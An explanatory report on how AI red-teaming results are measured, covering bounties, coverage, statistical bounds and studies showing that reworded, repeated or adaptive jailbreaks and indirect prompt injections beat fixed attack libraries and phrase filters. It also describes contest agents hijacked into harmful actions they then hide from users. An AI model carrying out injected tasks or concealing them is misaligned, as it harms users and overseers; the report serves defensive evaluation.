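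Bug bounties vary with the damage a flaw can do. For a critical flaw, Microsoft's Copilot programme pays up to $8,000 for manipulating a model's responses, $12,000 for disclosing information and $30,000 for injecting code. Companies also pay well for jailbreaks that are broad and dangerous enough. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of requests, if it gets detailed and harmful biological information past the company's filters. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got answers to all ten of its test questions, but only $10,000 for doing it with several prompts.

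Raw scan output won't earn this money. Anthropic requires a working demonstration and may close unverified reports from automated scanners or AI. Speakers at the CVE Program's forum complained that AI tools were flooding software maintainers with duplicates, false alarms and very long reports. One speaker was Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA, who helped write the original paper on garak.

### Legal protection for outside testers

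Hired testers have a contract, but outsiders usually have to rely on a safe harbour, a company's promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. Anthropic makes this promise in its main bounty policy. In return, testers must do only what is needed to prove the flaw, keep no data, leave other people's accounts alone and wait for written confirmation before telling anyone. Anthropic alone decides whether a tester acted in good faith. Microsoft also offers a safe harbour in its Copilot programme and tells researchers to use a personal test account.

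A promise like this binds only the company that makes it, not the other firms whose models or websites its product uses. Similarly, when a tool connects OpenAI's products to another service, OpenAI's rules require testers to follow that service's terms. Anthropic also requires testers to obey all applicable laws, so its promise does not protect them from prosecution.

People who look for jailbreaks are in a weaker position. Anthropic's safe harbour covers research on "vulnerabilities" under a policy that puts jailbreaks out of scope, and it is unclear whether the same protection covers someone who emails a jailbreak to the separate address. Those who join the Model Safety programme get explicit permission to attack the model, but they must sign a non-disclosure agreement and can't publish a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it. This keeps dangerous methods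 away from imitators, but also out of the public libraries that other companies use to test their own products.

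## What coverage means and what a passed test shows

A test can also find nothing that works against the email assistant, and its makers then have to decide how much to rely on that result. This depends partly on coverage, the share of a stated set of techniques, harms, components or inputs that the test examined. Customers can learn almost nothing from a claim of 95% coverage unless the company names the set.

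### Four kinds of coverage

| What the test covers | What a team counts against | What full coverage can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Known techniques | A taxonomy or a library | Techniques that nobody has catalogued |
| Harm categories | A policy or a list of risks | Failures in a category that got only a few weak tests |
| Components and attack stages | The system's design and a list of stages | Parts that nobody listed, and failures that need several parts |
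| Possible inputs | No known total | Full coverage is out of reach |

A team can calculate a percentage for the first three rows because somebody has written a list of items to count. The percentage depends on how finely the list is divided. If a team splits "fraud" into ten types and has tested only two of them, its coverage falls although its testing hasn't changed.

*AutoPI* (2026) describes an automated search for prompt injections against AI agents, guided by a taxonomy of techniques. It measures coverage as the share of entries in the taxonomy for which at least one injection worked, and recommends reporting this beside the attack success rate. This is good advice, since a tool can reach a high success rate by repeating one effective trick. But if no injection worked, coverage would be zero, however many techniques the tool had tried. In that case, the makers of the email assistant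 would need to know the share of techniques tried.

Variety also matters to developers because they train models on successful attacks, and this training protects least against attacks unlike those in the training data. According to *AutoPI*, Google DeepMind rewards its automated attacker for variety only when it finds fundamentally different techniques, not new wordings.

Coverage of harm categories can reach 100% very quickly. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts how many of six threat categories its attacks trigger, so six findings could be enough for a full score. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) presents a tool that generates attacks on agents, and reports that its first 500 successful attacks covered all 9 risk categories and all 12 attack strategies. Full coverage of both lists did not mean that testing was complete,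 because the lists give 108 combinations. By then the tool had reached more than 95 of them with one type of attack but only a little over 65 with the other, and both numbers were still growing.

To measure coverage by component and stage, the makers of the email assistant could list the model, the filters, the mailbox connection, the memory and the program that sends mail, then check each against the stages of an attack. This would show any stage they had skipped, such as scanning, which was missing from the AI papers Sinha and colleagues counted. The team can only list the components it knows about, and it could easily leave out an outdated video library.

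With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ ways to fill a 20-word message, so a library with a million entries covers practically none of them. Attachments, pictures and earlier messages, which the assistant also reads, add further possible inputs. But the total number of messages isn't a useful measure, because most are gibberish, many of the rest are rewordings of each other, and nobody knows how many are different enough to need their own test.

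### Why code coverage doesn't carry over

Software engineers have a well-established measure called code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests have run. The source code contains every line and branch, so a tool can count them exactly and show which lines no test has run.

Code coverage shows engineers which parts of a program their tests haven't run, but even full coverage doesn't prove that the program works. A line that divides one number by another will pass every test as long as none of them divides by zero.

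A language model has no such map. Its behaviour comes mainly from numbers set during training, and much the same code runs whether the message is a recipe or a jailbreak. One harmless question could therefore cover nearly all the code in the program that runs the model without testing the model's resistance to any manipulation. Code coverage is still just as useful for the ordinary software around the model, such as the part of the email assistant that checks permissions before forwarding a message.

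### From "nothing found" to "safe"

The argument "the library found nothing, so the system is safe" needs several premises, and some are much easier to check than others.

A passed test is meaningful only if the inputs reached the product that people will use and the evaluator would have recognised any manipulation that worked. A team can check both by running the same library against a copy of the product with its defences switched off. If that run also records no successes, something is probably wrong with the test.

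Testers must also have made enough attempts for a rare failure to appear. A team can calculate how many it needs, though the number is often larger than people expect.

A passed test shows how a product will behave in use only if the tested inputs resemble those the product will receive. When the concern is an attack, they usually don't, because a scammer can also read a public library of known manipulations and has good reason to try something that isn't in it.

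Finally, the library must test for every failure that matters. A run that tests only for injections and rude words provides no evidence about whether the assistant gives bad advice on medicines. Calling the system "safe" is a claim about all such failures, including ones nobody at the company has thought of.

A passed test shows only that the tested version resisted the inputs used, over the number of attempts made, as far as the evaluator could tell. This is still useful to know, especially when an earlier version failed the same test.

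### How much a clean run rules out

Suppose each try has the same chance *p* of success and the tries are independent. The chance that all *n* tries fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound on *p*, a tester asks how high *p* could be before a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The bound is nearly 10% after 30 clean tries and about 1% after 300. A tester would need three million clean tries to bring it down to one in a million. If the evaluator missed any successes, the true rate would be higher.

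An attack that succeeds only 1% of the time is likely to work eventually if the attacker can repeat it. The chance of at least one success in *k* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, where *p* is the chance of success on each try. At 1% per try, 100 tries give about a 63% chance of at least one success, and Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that 392 tries would raise this to 98%. So a product can pass 300 tries without a failure even though an attacker who made a few hundred more would probably break it.

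The tries are often less independent than they look. By default, garak collects five answers to each input, so 300 answers come from only 60 inputs. If some inputs always work and the rest never do, the four extra answers to each input add no information. The tester has then effectively run 60 tries, and the upper bound on the share of inputs that work is about 5%.

The bound also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tested ones. Chouldechova and colleagues define a success rate in terms of a threat model with three parts: what counts as success, a distribution of attackers' goals, and the conditions under which they work. Changing any of these changes the quantity being measured. Few libraries are random samples, given where their entries come from. If 300 requests taken from hobbyists' forums all fail, that result puts no limit on the success rate of a professional who writes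 new ones.

### What repetition does to a success rate

An average success rate can hide how a product responds to repeated attempts. Two chatbots might each comply with an average of 20% of the 100 harmful requests in a test. The first always complies with the same 20 requests and never with the other 80, while the second complies with each request one time in five. After 49 tries at every request, an attacker would have only 20 answers from the first chatbot but almost certainly all 100 from the second.

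Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect in real models. They sent 100 harmful requests to two versions of Meta's Llama 2, an older open model, and took 49 answers to each request at each of 49 settings. The share of answers that complied stayed around 20% at most settings, but the share of requests with at least one compliant answer in 49 rose as they made the model's choice of words more random. Greater randomness made many requests less likely to work on any one try, but gave a small chance to many that had practically none.

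In another experiment, they sent the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 a different set of 160 requests, 50 times each, with no jailbreak and with randomness set very high. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. The study that supplied the requests had reported 31% for a single try, and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks with about 50 tries. These figures are only roughly comparable, because the two groups used different judges and many of the requests were arguably harmless. They still suggest that much of a clever jailbreak's apparent power can come from asking repeatedly.

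### From a small test to wide use

A product with a million users will receive far more inputs than any team can test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to predict failures at that scale from small tests.

Jones and colleagues estimated the chance that each query would produce a bad answer, which they call its elicitation probability, rather than recording only whether it did. A query that has never produced a bad answer in testing may still have a one in 10,000 chance of doing so. The highest elicitation probability tends to rise as the number of queries grows, and they found that it does so in a regular way. When they plotted −log(−log *p*) for the riskiest queries, where *p* is the elicitation probability, against the logarithm of the number of queries, the points fell roughly on a straight line. They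 therefore fitted the line to the ten riskiest queries in the test and extended it to larger numbers of queries.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries produces the behaviour with probability 10⁻⁴, and the riskiest of 1,000 with probability 10⁻². The tenfold increase in queries has halved the exponent. If each further tenfold increase halves it again, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will produce the behaviour one time in ten, and the riskiest of 100,000 about one time in three. A test that took one answer to each of the 1,000 queries could easily have found nothing.

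To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to predict the highest risk among up to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time in the comparison they highlight, from 900 queries to 90,000. Some errors were much larger, and the average error over all settings was equivalent to a factor of about 50. The forecasts underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

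Most of these tests measured the chance that the model would produce one exact sentence, because a developer can calculate that from the model's probabilities with little computation. A smaller experiment used at least 100 whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each query. Its predictions of whether the riskiest query would work more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases.

This is the best published method for using a small test that found no failures to estimate how a model will behave in wide use, but its conditions are demanding. The test queries must come from the same source as the later ones, and Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who don't adapt. They extrapolated by at most a factor of about a thousand, while popular models receive billions of queries a day. The method also needs good estimates of very small probabilities. An ordinary garak log can't provide them,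 because it shows only that an attack input failed five times out of five.

### Estimating what nobody found

When two teams find weaknesses, the overlap between their lists can help estimate how many weaknesses both teams missed. Biologists use the same idea, called capture-recapture, to count animals.

Suppose team A finds 20 weaknesses in the email assistant, team B finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. B found half of A's weaknesses. If B was equally likely to find any weakness, then its 15 should be about half of the total, so the estimated total is 30. Together the teams found 25, so about five remain undiscovered. In general, the estimated total is *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the lists and *m* is the overlap. For small numbers, statisticians prefer Chapman's version, (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1, which gives 29.5 here.

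The estimate is too low if the teams share a library. Suppose the assistant has 60 weaknesses. Ten are in the library, so both teams find them. Each team also independently finds 10 of the other 50, and by chance two of those are the same. The lists have 20 entries each, with 12 in common, and the formula gives a total of 33. The teams would believe they had missed about five weaknesses when they had missed 32. Separate libraries don't fully solve this, because some weaknesses are easier for everybody to find.

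Teams that divide the work cause the opposite error. If one team tests attachments and the other message text, their lists will hardly overlap and the estimate will be far too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes this problem in a count of links between mathematical results, where an author had to cite by label or by name and so seldom did both.

Engineers have used capture-recapture for decades to estimate how many defects remain after a software inspection, and HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* recounts how the security specialist Dan Geer applied it to software vulnerabilities. Nobody appears to have published such an estimate for the findings of AI red teams. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) cites the two closest uses. One study estimated how complete an "LLM security audit" was.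 The other used the method to count labelling errors found by model judges, but the resulting ranges were too wide to be better than a plain count.

Theodoro tested the method in experiments where the right answer was known. Several logs each recorded some of an AI agent's actions, and the method used their overlap to estimate how many actions were missing from all of them. In a live test in which logging components failed and restarted, the 95% range contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs, excluding 23 others that had problems with their records. That success depended on one log of a different kind, which recorded the final state of the system. With only the two similar logs, the range contained the true number in 10 runs.

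In a simulation, Theodoro made the other logs lose 20% more of the actions that the final record couldn't show. The estimated range then contained the true number only 19% of the time and was barely wider than before, so the result would have given the user no sign of the error. An estimate based on two red teams that both overlook subtle weaknesses could be wrong in the same way. The teams would also have to agree on when two findings are the same weakness. Theodoro's estimates got worse when he matched records by what an action did rather than by an exact identifier, which red-team findings lack.

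A single team can make a rougher estimate from how often it sees each weakness. Suppose it sorts 200 successful attacks by the weakness they exploit, and 30 weaknesses appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next success reveals a new weakness is then 30/200, or 15%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which uses this estimate for facts in training data, also quotes a bound on its error. At 95% confidence, the error could be as large as 36 percentage points for 200 attacks, which makes the bound useless at that size, but only about 5 points for 10,000 attacks.

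*STADS* (2018) applies related estimates to ordinary software testing, treating each new kind of program behaviour as a species. One of them gives a lower bound on the total number of kinds, including those not yet seen. If testers found 30 weaknesses once and 15 twice, the same method would add roughly 30²/(2 × 15), or 30, undiscovered weaknesses to the number found. Because this is a lower bound, a team can use it to estimate that weaknesses remain, but not to conclude that it has found them all. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends Good-Turing to the conditions that machine-learning systems meet in use, though not to red-teaming.

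These estimates assume that each attack is drawn independently from the same source, and a tester who keeps reusing a successful trick breaks that assumption. None of them helps after a run with no findings, because there is nothing to compare.

### What laws and official guidance require

The EU requires adversarial testing of the most advanced models but sets no figure for coverage. Article 55 of the AI Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Their developers must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The duty began in August 2025. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reports that it became enforceable a year later. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers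 from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026.

Developers can comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and gives red-teaming as one of several example methods. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code lists four risks that every signatory must consider: weapons such as chemical and biological ones, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. These four are a minimum, and the code doesn't set a number of tests for any of them. Signatories must test their safeguards at a "breadth and depth appropriate" to how much they rely on those safeguards. They must also try at least as hard as the misusers they are worried about. The chapter gives 20 business days as enough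 time for most evaluations. The code's lead drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these obligations.

The missing numbers were a deliberate choice. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) told readers not to expect key performance indicators, meaning measurable targets, in the final version. It strengthened the reporting duties instead, including one that requires developers to give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The Office can ask for more. Five samples can help an official understand what a test was like, but if 1% of the answers were failures, the chance of seeing one would be only about 5%.

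In the United States, NIST published its profile for generative AI in July 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Redoubt Forge's *NIST AI 600-1*, a summary by an outside company, describes the profile's actions as suggestions, not technical requirements, so the profile seems unlikely to impose any coverage figure. NIST also warns that jailbreak tests may not systematically assess validity or reliability, according to OpenTrain AI's *AI Red Teaming as an Evaluation Data Problem*. NIST's separate profile on AI and cybersecurity was still a preliminary draft in January 2026, and the agency was collecting comments for the next version (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*).

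## What fixed libraries have been found to miss

A developer can follow all of this guidance, find that no manipulation in the library works, and still not know how many others would. Researchers have measured what libraries miss in a few cases, mostly by attacking the same system with stored manipulations and then with new or reworded ones. The new or reworded ones usually worked much better, though a large gap can result from a weak library as easily as from a clever attacker.

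### From 11% to 81%

The best-known measurement comes from the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST that is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its January 2025 *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes a test of agents built on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to indirect injection.

The testers used AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. In each scenario, the agent encounters an indirect injection while doing an ordinary task, and the attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task.

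The strongest of the existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI staff and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using a random selection of the office tasks, and tested them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three settings.

The comparison is fair because the model and the setting stayed the same, and the held-back tasks guard against attacks that work only on the examples used to develop them. But both figures describe the best attack in a group, so they don't show how typical new and old attacks compare. CAISI also gives no figure for how long the red team worked, and the test covered one model, which is now two years old.

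A company that had run only the old attacks would have correctly found that the upgraded model resisted them much better than its predecessor did. It would have been wrong only if it had concluded that about nine in ten hijacking attempts in general would fail.

CAISI also found that repeating attacks raised the average success rate across five of the attackers' tasks from 57% with a single attempt to 80% with 25. The average stayed well below 100% because it included some attacks that failed nearly every time. It also combined tasks of very different seriousness, from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program.

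In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to get past 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original tests of most had reported attack success rates near zero.

### Changing the words

Sometimes an attacker only needs to reword a known attack. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, built four small servers that imitate a language-model application. One had no defences. Another had only a filter for well-known jailbreak phrases, and another had only limits on use, such as a maximum number of requests per second. The last had both the filter and the limits, along with a login for its tools and a check for leaked credentials.

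Maiorano fixed a library of 17 probes before the first run and ran it ten times against each server. For the paraphrase test, Maiorano used a separate set of 60 attacks and had Gemini 2.5 Flash reword each one five times.

| Defences | Findings from the 17 probes | Blocked, of 60 other attacks | Blocked, of 300 rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0% | 0% |
| Phrase filter | 25 | 10% | 2% |
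| Limits on use | 6 | 0% | 0% |
| All of them | 0 | 10% | 2% |

One probe can produce several findings because the software sends it to several addresses on the same server. The counts were the same in all ten runs, as expected from simple programs with fixed answers.

The server with every defence had a perfect score on the 17 probes, but it blocked only 6 of the 60 other attacks, even in their original wording. This was partly because 32 of the 60 belonged to categories that the phrase filter was never meant to handle. But the filter also missed most of the attacks it was meant for. It blocked 4 of 20 jailbreaks as written and 5 of 100 reworded ones. It blocked 2 of 8 attempts to extract the standing instructions as written, and none of the 40 reworded ones. In the main run, the filter alone had removed every finding in these two categories, largely because it matched phrases from the same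 famous jailbreaks that the probes used.

When Maiorano first ran the paraphrase test at full speed, the servers with limits on use seemed to block 98% to 100% of the attacks, but they were rejecting requests because too many had arrived in one second. Once Maiorano slowed the test down, the server that had only these limits blocked none of the attacks. The same effect hid jailbreaks in the main run, so the 6 in the table overstates the protection. Any company that runs a library quickly against a product with a rate limit could mistake rejected requests for blocked attacks, and an attacker who sent requests slowly wouldn't be affected by the limit.

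The numbers are small, and the fall from 4 in 20 to 5 in 100 is only just larger than chance would easily explain. A phrase filter is also about the crudest defence available. Maiorano put a real model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, behind the full set of defences and found the same blocking rates. But apart from requests rejected outright, the test counted a response as a refusal only if it contained the filter's own stock phrase, so if Gemini declined in other words, the test recorded a failure to block. The study is good evidence that a phrase filter can stop every jailbreak in a fixed library and very few others, but it shows little about how well a trained model copes with rewording.

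Rewordings can also fill up the library. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH ran two automated attack tools against the same small model on 560 practice tasks. One tool collected 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers then trained a copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies against three attacks that neither had been trained on.

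The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. In its weakest result, it failed to resist attacks on 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other copy. A gap of eight tasks could be luck, and the researchers had picked those 40 because simple attacks already worked on them. But the copy trained on the larger collection did worse in three of the four set-ups. The researchers think this is at least partly because a tool that finds a successful trick keeps reusing it. Both tools had checks meant to force variety, but the checks measured differences in wording, which a tool can produce by changing capital letters.

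The researchers' own tool rewards a working attack for using a technique it hasn't found before. Ready-made injections succeeded less than 0.5% of the time against agents trained with the tool. Attackers who kept rewriting their injections for about 250 tries succeeded against up to 10% of the 40 weak spots. The figures suggest another large gap between static and adaptive testing, but they come from different sets of tasks, one made up entirely of known weaknesses.

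### What people found in the agent competitions

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public contests in which people attack AI agents for prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one it held with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025, in which participants used both direct and indirect attacks against agents with simulated tools. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor from late 2025 that allowed only indirect attacks. In most of its scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and then gave the user an answer that did not reveal it.

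| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Nearly 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | About 3.4 | About 3.2 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

Participants broke every model in both contests, and in the first they did so in every scenario. In the second, they broke Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards its results.

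Models may have improved despite the similar success rates, because the later contest set a harder task. But comparing the 3.2% with the overall success rate of 12.7% in the first contest's report (5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones) could exaggerate the improvement. The 12.7% is a share of user sessions, whereas the 3.2% is a share of attempts, and a session can presumably contain many attempts. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Gray Swan researcher Zou gives a third figure of about one violation in every 25 chats.

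In the late 2025 contest, success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are hard to apply to a real product. Unlike most real scammers, participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But they had only one message in which to cause it. They also chose which anonymised models and scenarios to attack, and a few skilled people produced a large part of the results.

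Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest. Participants showed no sign of running out of attacks, even on the strongest models. After 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, another 1,000 would probably have produced about five more successes.

Neither contest ran an older library against the same agents in the same scenarios, so the results can't show what share of these successes a library would have missed. Gray Swan's transfer experiments come closer to measuring that share.

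### Whether a successful attack works elsewhere

After the second contest, Dziemian and colleagues sent 2,679 of the successful attacks to 15 models, including two that had not taken part. They were in effect using the contest's results as a library and testing how well the attacks transferred from one model to another.

Attacks that had broken robust models worked better on weak models than the reverse. The 44 stored attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on every other model, 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models, 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Claude Opus 4.5. The first contest showed the same tendency, and Zou puts the share of its attacks that work on other models at 15% to 50%. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*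 repeats the finding about direction, but CAISI's staff helped analyse the data, so this is not independent confirmation.

When someone chooses a library, its size therefore matters less than which models its attacks first worked on. If the makers of the email assistant build it on a robust model and test it with a thousand injections that worked on weaker models, every injection could easily fail, and that would be very little evidence that the assistant is secure.

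Gray Swan's public release is an extreme case. To limit misuse, the company published only 95 of the attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models. That was a responsible choice, but a developer who tests one of those closed models with them should expect them all to fail. Gray Swan offers to run the full set on request, and it gave all the data to the British and American government institutes.

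A single missing entry can also matter a great deal. In the contest, one group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all submitted by one participant, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models between them. A library without that person's idea might have missed a weakness shared across much of the industry.

### More robust models and fewer people who can break them

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanies a model from the developer Reflection AI, lists further rounds of the contests through August 2026. In October, Gray Swan opened its largest contest yet, with $300,000 in prizes, according to Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026), which appeared before the contest ended.

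Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that models had become substantially more robust. In the company's first contest, in September 2024, participants broke some chatbots within minutes, and clever participants could usually break even the best within about a day. Attacking an agent now takes more technical skill, and Fredrikson said fewer people are both able and willing to do it. As models get better at resisting stored attacks, developers depend more on these people to test them, even though they are becoming harder to find.

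*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, July 2026) quotes figures that support Fredrikson's account. On one indirect-injection benchmark, a single attempt against Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%.

The models, tasks and attackers in these tests all differ from those behind CAISI's 81%, so the results do not show that the risk has fallen by a factor of forty. It is fairer to compare Opus 5 with Sol, which was tested on the same benchmark, or with Opus 5's predecessor, Opus 4.8, against which attacks succeeded 5.5% of the time within 15 attempts.

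People can also fail to find a working attack. Willison (2026) discussed a public test in June in which about 6,000 attempts to attack an AI assistant all failed. If the attempts had been independent and random, the success rate would be below about 0.05%. But Willison warned that the failures were no guarantee against "someone with a more sophisticated approach", and he advised against using such a system where an injection could do irreversible damage.

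### What a library measures well

Libraries are much better at separating weak systems from strong ones than at proving that a strong one is safe. In September 2026 the AI data company Scale sent six models 1,849 human-written prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A language model judged whether each answer was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on.

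*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the leading open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, broke the rules on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model broke them on under 16%, and the two best did so on under 1%.

Errors by the judge are unlikely to explain a difference that large. The judge flagged fewer than 1% of one model's answers, so it can't have wrongly flagged many of that model's harmless ones. It would have to be far less accurate on the open-weight model's answers to produce 44% by mistake. A judge's accuracy can differ between models that write in different styles, but probably not by that much.

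The test also took little effort for what it showed. Six models produced about 11,000 answers, which would take a person some 90 hours to grade at 30 seconds each. With a model grading the answers, a company choosing between suppliers could repeat the test whenever a new model came out.

The same library is much less useful for choosing between the two best models. Each had at most 18 violations, so a few misjudged answers could reverse their order. Every prompt was also a single message, while real attackers split a job into harmless-looking pieces or have an agent write and run the code. Oathout and colleagues recommend testing models as coding agents and having security experts judge what the agents build. Scale sells that kind of work, but the advice agrees with the evidence from CAISI and Gray Swan.

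Scale also counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure, because most people who ask for help with security are developers, students or defenders. A buyer would need figures for both kinds of failure.

The contests support libraries more than their organisers' warnings about static tests might suggest. From the spring 2025 contest, Gray Swan built a benchmark of 4,700 stored attacks and ran it against 19 models. Models failed on 20% to 60% of the kinds of forbidden behaviour when given one attack for each. When given ten, most failed on nearly all of them, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest. This was a static test, since the attacks were fixed in advance. Much of the gap between static and adaptive testing comes from static tests using old attacks, or attacks that beat only weak models.

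The models also ranked in roughly the same order against stored attacks as they had against live participants. After the late 2025 contest, 2.5% of the stored attacks worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% on Qwen3 VL. The main exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been the weakest model by a wide margin against live participants, but fewer stored attacks worked on it (45%) than on Qwen3 VL or Amazon's Nova Premier. Some of the agreement was a result of the method, because the stored attacks came from the same contest and included those that had already beaten the model being tested.

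### How much conventional security testing finds

Conventional security testing also misses things. For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to attack a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. The university already scanned for vulnerabilities every month and set deadlines for fixing them.

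The ten people found 49 different vulnerabilities that the researchers confirmed. Each person found at least one critical flaw, serious enough to give an attacker control of a system. But no one found more than 13 vulnerabilities, about a quarter of the total, and two people found only three each.

The ten professionals' lists hardly overlapped. Two vulnerabilities appeared on most lists, but most of the others appeared on only one or two. The lists contained 69 valid reports of 49 different vulnerabilities. If at least six people reported each of the two common ones, then only one person reported each of at least 37 others. By the Good-Turing method, the next valid report would then have a better than even chance of describing a new vulnerability. This estimate is rough, because the reports weren't random draws from one pool, but the ten professionals clearly hadn't found every vulnerability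 in the network.

The study is weaker evidence about scanners. Lin and colleagues don't compare the 49 flaws with the results of the monthly scans, so some may already have been on the university's list of flaws to repair. The testers also ran scanners and checked the output by hand. The best two combined scanning with thorough manual analysis, while the weaker ones relied too heavily on their tools. So the study shows that skilled people found many flaws despite regular scanning, but not what share of those flaws the scanner had missed.

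Participants also had at most ten hours of active work, while most penetration tests last one or two weeks. More time would probably have raised their totals. The university's staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have stopped, which probably inflated the totals.

These results can't be compared directly with an attack success rate. Lin and colleagues counted distinct flaws, whereas AgentDojo and Gray Swan counted attempts or scenarios in which an attack worked, and a thousand successes may all exploit one weakness. An 11% success rate for a library therefore doesn't show that it does worse than a penetration tester who finds a quarter of the known flaws. None of these studies made a fair comparison, which would give a library, an adaptive tool and a human team the same product and budget, then count the separate weaknesses each one found.

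The comparison within the study is much fairer, because Lin and colleagues gave AI agents the same kind of computer as the people and counted only the agents' first ten hours. The best agent, built by the researchers, made 11 reports, nine of them valid, and came second overall on a score combining difficulty and severity. That version cost about $59 an hour, close to a US penetration tester's average pay. A version that cost $18 an hour came seventh, and nearly half of its reports were wrong. Both ran on models from 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

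The agent and the people missed different things. Eight of the ten people found a serious flaw in a remote-control tool whose graphical interface the agent struggled to use. Both versions of the agent broke into an old server that none of the people did, as they gave up when modern browsers would not load its page.

Lin and colleagues then gave the agent hints about four flaws that people had found and it had missed. With enough help, it found each of them at least once, so it had the technical ability but hadn't recognised what was worth investigating.
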